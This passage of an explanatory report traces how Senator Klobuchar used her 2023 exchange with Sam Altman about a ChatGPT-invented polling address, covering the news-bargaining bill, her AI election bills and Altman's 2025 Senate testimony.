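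Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the bill. Free Press, a media-reform group, called it a giveaway to large media companies at the expense of small and non-commercial outlets in *Senate Judiciary Committee Passes a Bad Journalism Bill* (2023). Public Knowledge partly supports this criticism, noting that the bill's limit of 1,500 employees would have excluded only three newspaper publishers and did not apply to broadcasters, so Sinclair, with about 13,000 employees, could have joined a group. It also objects that outlets earning less than $100,000 a year could not take part, though the text as introduced was more generous and also admitted non-profits and publications with a registered serial number.

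A second objection concerned copyright. Public Knowledge argues that charging platforms for access could become a charge for linking, and that applying the bill to AI training would undermine fair use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected instead that the bill singled out certain companies by their market value and number of users.

The bill also raised opposing fears about speech. Some opponents expected it to encourage censorship of conservatives, according to The Washington Times (2023), while Public Knowledge expected platforms to leave up more false and hateful material to avoid accusations of viewpoint discrimination. The fear of censorship seems overstated, because the bill barred the parties from negotiating over how a platform ranks, labels or filters content.

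Supporters replied that publishers needed protection from much stronger companies. Eleven state attorneys general described the bill as a remedy for that imbalance, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Help Preserve Local Journalism*. The Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the companies were holding Americans "hostage" by threatening to cut off news to avoid paying for it. That is a fair complaint about their power, but it is also a reason to doubt the bill, since Meta carried out the same threat in Canada and the publishers fared worse than Meta did.

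By the end of markup day, the bill faced opposition in both chambers. The Washington Times reported that Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House, had declared it dead in the House and that Padilla planned to stop it in the Senate. On 18 July 2023 it went onto the Senate's calendar of bills ready for debate, the last action listed in GovInfo's official status file. The Senate never took it up, lobbyists failed to get it into the annual defence bill, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

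In June 2026, Klobuchar and Grassley revived a different measure, on platform competition, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). News publishers are also backing the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who had co-sponsored the JCPA, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced on 18 November 2026. Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026) describes it as transparency legislation supported by 131 organisations. Public Knowledge, which opposed the JCPA, had also proposed requiring AI crawlers to identify themselves. A publisher that can see which company's bot is copying its site can block it or ask for payment, though a small publisher would still have to ask alone.

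## How did she use the hearing afterwards?

Klobuchar retold the polling-place example four months after the hearing, to argue that AI could stop people from voting as well as damage candidates. That seems to be the only time she publicly cited her exchange with Altman. She talked about AI often between 2023 and 2026, so she may have mentioned it in passing elsewhere. But she didn't use the example in two Senate speeches she gave on AI and elections in 2024, or in her questions to Altman when he returned to the Senate in 2025.

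### The retelling in September 2023

On 27 September 2023 Klobuchar chaired a Rules Committee hearing on AI and elections. Most of the examples in her opening statement were fakes of politicians. In one video, which nearly 200,000 users saw in a week, a fake Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, said people from the opposing party should not be able to vote. Klobuchar also described an AI-generated image of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, and a service that could imitate Joe Biden's voice. She then said the risks were "not just about candidates" but also about "people being able to vote", and gave the Bloomington tweet as her example.

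*AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), the official record of a Senate Rules Committee hearing that September, quotes Klobuchar as saying, "In the Judiciary hearing, I actually just simply asked ChatGPT". In May she had told Altman that "we just asked ChatGPT", meaning herself and her staff, and had read out part of the result. She did not put the request to ChatGPT while questioning Altman, although the September version suggests she did. She or an aide may have typed it in the hearing room before her turn. The stenographer did not introduce the change, since Klobuchar's office published the same wording.

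She also changed the question. The prompt she read out in May ended "Where should we go?", but in September she said she had noted that there were sometimes lines and asked what voters should do. The September version makes ChatGPT look worse than it was, because the real prompt invited it to name a destination.

Her main point holds regardless of who typed the request or when, because ChatGPT had produced an invented address. She added that the problem was more likely to occur as an election approached. That is reasonable if she meant that more voters would be asking, but an approaching election does not itself make a model more likely to invent answers.

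### What the witnesses said about false voting information

Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, testified next. In his prepared text, *Testimony of The Honorable Steve Simon, Minnesota Secretary of State*, Simon (2023) warned that a chatbot could mislead voters without anyone's bad intent, by failing to account for the differences between state election systems. He cited Max Hailperin, a Minnesota computer scientist who had asked ChatGPT about the state's election law and received several wrong answers. When he spoke, Simon added that Hailperin had done much the same as Klobuchar. No other witness or senator referred to her example.

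Hailperin's test was arguably better evidence than hers, because he asked about the law directly instead of requesting a tweet based on a mistaken idea of how voting works. Simon thought such errors were unlikely to be intentional misdirection but still called them a danger to voters.

Simon treated deliberate deception separately. He recalled that more than 20 years earlier, someone had distributed a leaflet in one neighbourhood saying that people with surnames from A to L would vote on Tuesday and everyone else on Wednesday. He asked the senators to imagine the same message as a convincing email or deepfake. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, later asked him whether using an imitation of Barack Obama to tell people to vote on Wednesday would break election law. Simon called it "a tough one" and said it was arguably illegal, if not under election law then as fraud.

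Ari Cohn, a lawyer at TechFreedom, a group that campaigns for free speech online, was sceptical of Klobuchar's bills but made the most useful remark for her argument. He argued that even false political speech has constitutional protection and that AI posed no unique threat to political debate. But he made an exception for falsehoods about where to vote or how to register, the kind of harm in the Bloomington example. There he thought the government's interest in regulating was "at its most compelling". Klobuchar did not follow this up, and returned to fake candidates in her own questions and closing remarks.

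### Three remedies that would not have fixed the tweet

Klobuchar proposed a ban on the worst deepfakes of candidates, disclaimers on other advertisements made with AI, and clearer powers for the Federal Election Commission. None of these measures would apply to a chatbot that makes up an address for a user who asks in good faith.

The ban was in the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which she had just introduced with Hawley, Coons and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The bill would prohibit distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of federal candidates to influence an election. It would exempt parody, satire and news reporting, and allow the candidate depicted to sue. The Bloomington tweet was plain text and did not mention a candidate.

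On disclaimers, Klobuchar pointed to Clarke's House bill, the companion to the one she had mentioned in May. Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, objected that cameras and editing software already rely on AI, so the requirement could apply to almost every campaign advertisement. Cohn said that if everything carries a disclosure, "nothing has a disclosure". Klobuchar told him she appreciated the point, and at the end of the hearing she said the question of which advertisements to cover had been the most eye-opening part of the day.

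Her next disclaimer bill seems to reflect that criticism. She introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, in March 2024. It would apply only to political advertisements substantially generated by AI, and it would cover audio, which the 2023 bill omitted. But it would not cover a chatbot's answer to a voter, which is not a political advertisement, and labeling the tweet as AI-written would not have corrected the wrong address in it.

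The third remedy involved the Federal Election Commission, which had deadlocked that summer over whether it could regulate deceptive AI-generated campaign advertisements and was now taking public comments. Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the commission, explained that it can already stop candidates from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking for an opponent. He wanted the commission to confirm that this power covers AI, and Congress to extend the rule to everyone. That would help against cloned voices, but it would not address ChatGPT sending voters to Elm Street, because no one was being impersonated.

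The Rules Committee approved the deepfake and disclaimer bills on 15 May 2024, each by 9 votes to 2, according to Senator Klobuchar's office's *Senate Committee Passes Three Bills to Safeguard Elections From AI*. No Republican on the committee voted for either bill, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*, although both had Democratic and Republican sponsors and Axios' *Election-related AI bills advance out of Senate Rules* (2024) called them bipartisan.

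On 31 July Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the deepfake bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, blocked the request. According to the Congressional Record (2024), she thought the bill was too broad and expected its vague terms to discourage lawful speech. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025, so both expired. Any reintroduced version will also expire unless Congress enacts it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

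### The bill that came closer

In March 2024 Klobuchar and Collins introduced the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act. The bill would require the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports state and local election offices, to write voluntary guidelines on AI with help from the government's standards institute. According to Klobuchar's office, the guidelines would cover the use of AI in running elections, cybersecurity, the sharing of election information and the spread of disinformation.

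This is the only one of her proposals that has much to do with the Bloomington problem. Guidelines on sharing information could advise a county to check what the main chatbots tell its voters, report mistakes to the companies and publish polling-place data in a form the chatbots can use. The last of these resembles what OpenAI now does through Democracy Works. But the bill would not require election offices to follow the advice, or require OpenAI to do anything. Klobuchar also presented it as a response to deliberate deception ("AI is being used to spread disinformation about voting"), not to mistakes in answers to ordinary questions.

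The bill had the easiest path of the three. The Rules Committee approved it 11 to 0, but it did not become law. The National Association of Counties' *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation* reports that Laphonza Butler, a California Democrat, added a requirement to study how people used AI in the 2024 elections.

Klobuchar and Collins later reintroduced the bill with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*, from Klobuchar's office, repeats her 2024 statement word for word and does not mention the tweet. The new version faces the same January 2027 deadline.

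She did get the commission to act without a law. In January 2024, robocalls imitating Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Klobuchar and Collins then wrote to the commission to ask for "comprehensive guidance" for election administrators, CBS News reported. In February the commissioners voted unanimously to let election offices spend federal election funds on countering AI-generated disinformation. An office could presumably use that money to correct a false polling address that was circulating widely, but not one that a chatbot had given to a single voter.

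### The 2024 speeches

The New Hampshire calls probably help explain why Klobuchar stopped using the Bloomington example. The Bloomington tweet was a test and didn't help her argue for any of the bills she was trying to pass. The calls did, because they impersonated a candidate in a real attempt to keep people from voting.

When she asked the Senate to pass the deepfake bill in July 2024, she described the robocalls, the Warren video, the Fauci image and a parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk had shared. She also told senators that witnesses from both parties had agreed on the threat "when we had our hearing", but she was referring to her own Rules Committee hearing rather than the one with Altman. At the Rules Committee hearing, she had asked all five witnesses whether AI posed a risk to elections, and they had nodded.

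She spoke again on 24 September 2024, after voting had begun. The Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* shows her returning to the robocalls and the Harris video, which she said people had seen more than 130 million times in four days. She also warned about foreign interference and people who try to stop others from voting. She did not use the polling-place example, though it would have fitted there. Her account of the New Hampshire calls was imprecise. She told the Senate that AI had not created the voice, although her office had earlier described the calls as AI-generated.

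In both speeches, Klobuchar named OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce as supporters of the deepfake bill. Executives from OpenAI and IBM had testified at the May 2023 hearing, where Altman said he hoped industry and government could work together on elections. OpenAI's support for the bill is some evidence that he meant it. But the company conceded little, because the bill targets people who distribute fake audio, images and video of candidates and would not have made OpenAI answerable for a wrong polling address.

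Klobuchar's other remarks from that year are too general to count as citations of the hearing. At the May markup she said that democracy might never recover if people could no longer tell true from false. Her office's *Klobuchar Statement on Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Roadmap*, from the same day, lists elections and journalism among her priorities, the two subjects she had raised with Altman, but does not mention him or their exchange.

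### Questioning Altman again in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee with executives from Microsoft and the computing companies AMD and CoreWeave. He began by recalling that he had been there about two years earlier, when ChatGPT was "a curiosity", but neither he nor Klobuchar mentioned the questions she had asked him then.

She first asked whether he agreed that regulation should focus on the riskiest uses of AI, as a bill she had written with John Thune, the Republican leader, would do. He said that made a lot of sense to him, and she did not ask what had changed since 2023, when he was calling for a licensing agency. His agreement meant less than it might have then. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Altman now repeatedly rejected specific proposals for regulation and said that making companies vet their systems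 before release would be "disastrous".

She then turned to a subject close to the one she had raised in 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) records her citing a New York Times report that hallucinations, "a new word to me", were getting worse. Calling the word new was odd, because Blumenthal and Coons had both used it at the 2023 hearing and she had brought an example of a hallucination herself. She asked what standards or metrics OpenAI used to judge whether its training data and its models' answers were correct.

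Klobuchar had asked how OpenAI measured accuracy, but Altman did not name any metrics. He said that hallucinations were "getting much better" overall, that the problem was not entirely solved, and that ChatGPT now cited sources. Without a metric, Klobuchar had no way to check his claim of improvement. His answer does not necessarily contradict the newspaper, since a new model can do worse on particular tests while the product improves for most users.

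He also said that users were smart and understood when to rely on these systems. He had told Blumenthal something similar in 2023, but had worried then that people would check less as the models improved. Now he said the company used to have that worry. Klobuchar said "we will be watching that" and moved on, much as she had after his answer about the tweet.

She also raised payment for news, but she asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, rather than Altman, whose company several newspapers were suing by then. Smith had testified before the Judiciary Committee about her bargaining bill. He said that Microsoft supported collective negotiation by newspapers, and that Congress, the courts and private agreements would each settle part of the copyright dispute.

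In a second round, which Senator Klobuchar's office included in its transcript, she asked both men about AI copies of people's voices and faces. Altman said he did not believe it would be possible to stop people from generating them, because freely available models could already do it. He thought limiting mass distribution and teaching the public what to expect were more realistic. As in 2023, he focused largely on what happens after a model produces the content. Klobuchar replied that there had to be some way to enforce the rules, such as damages, and he agreed. In her one written question to him afterwards, she asked whether AI would leave junior software engineers without a way to become senior ones.
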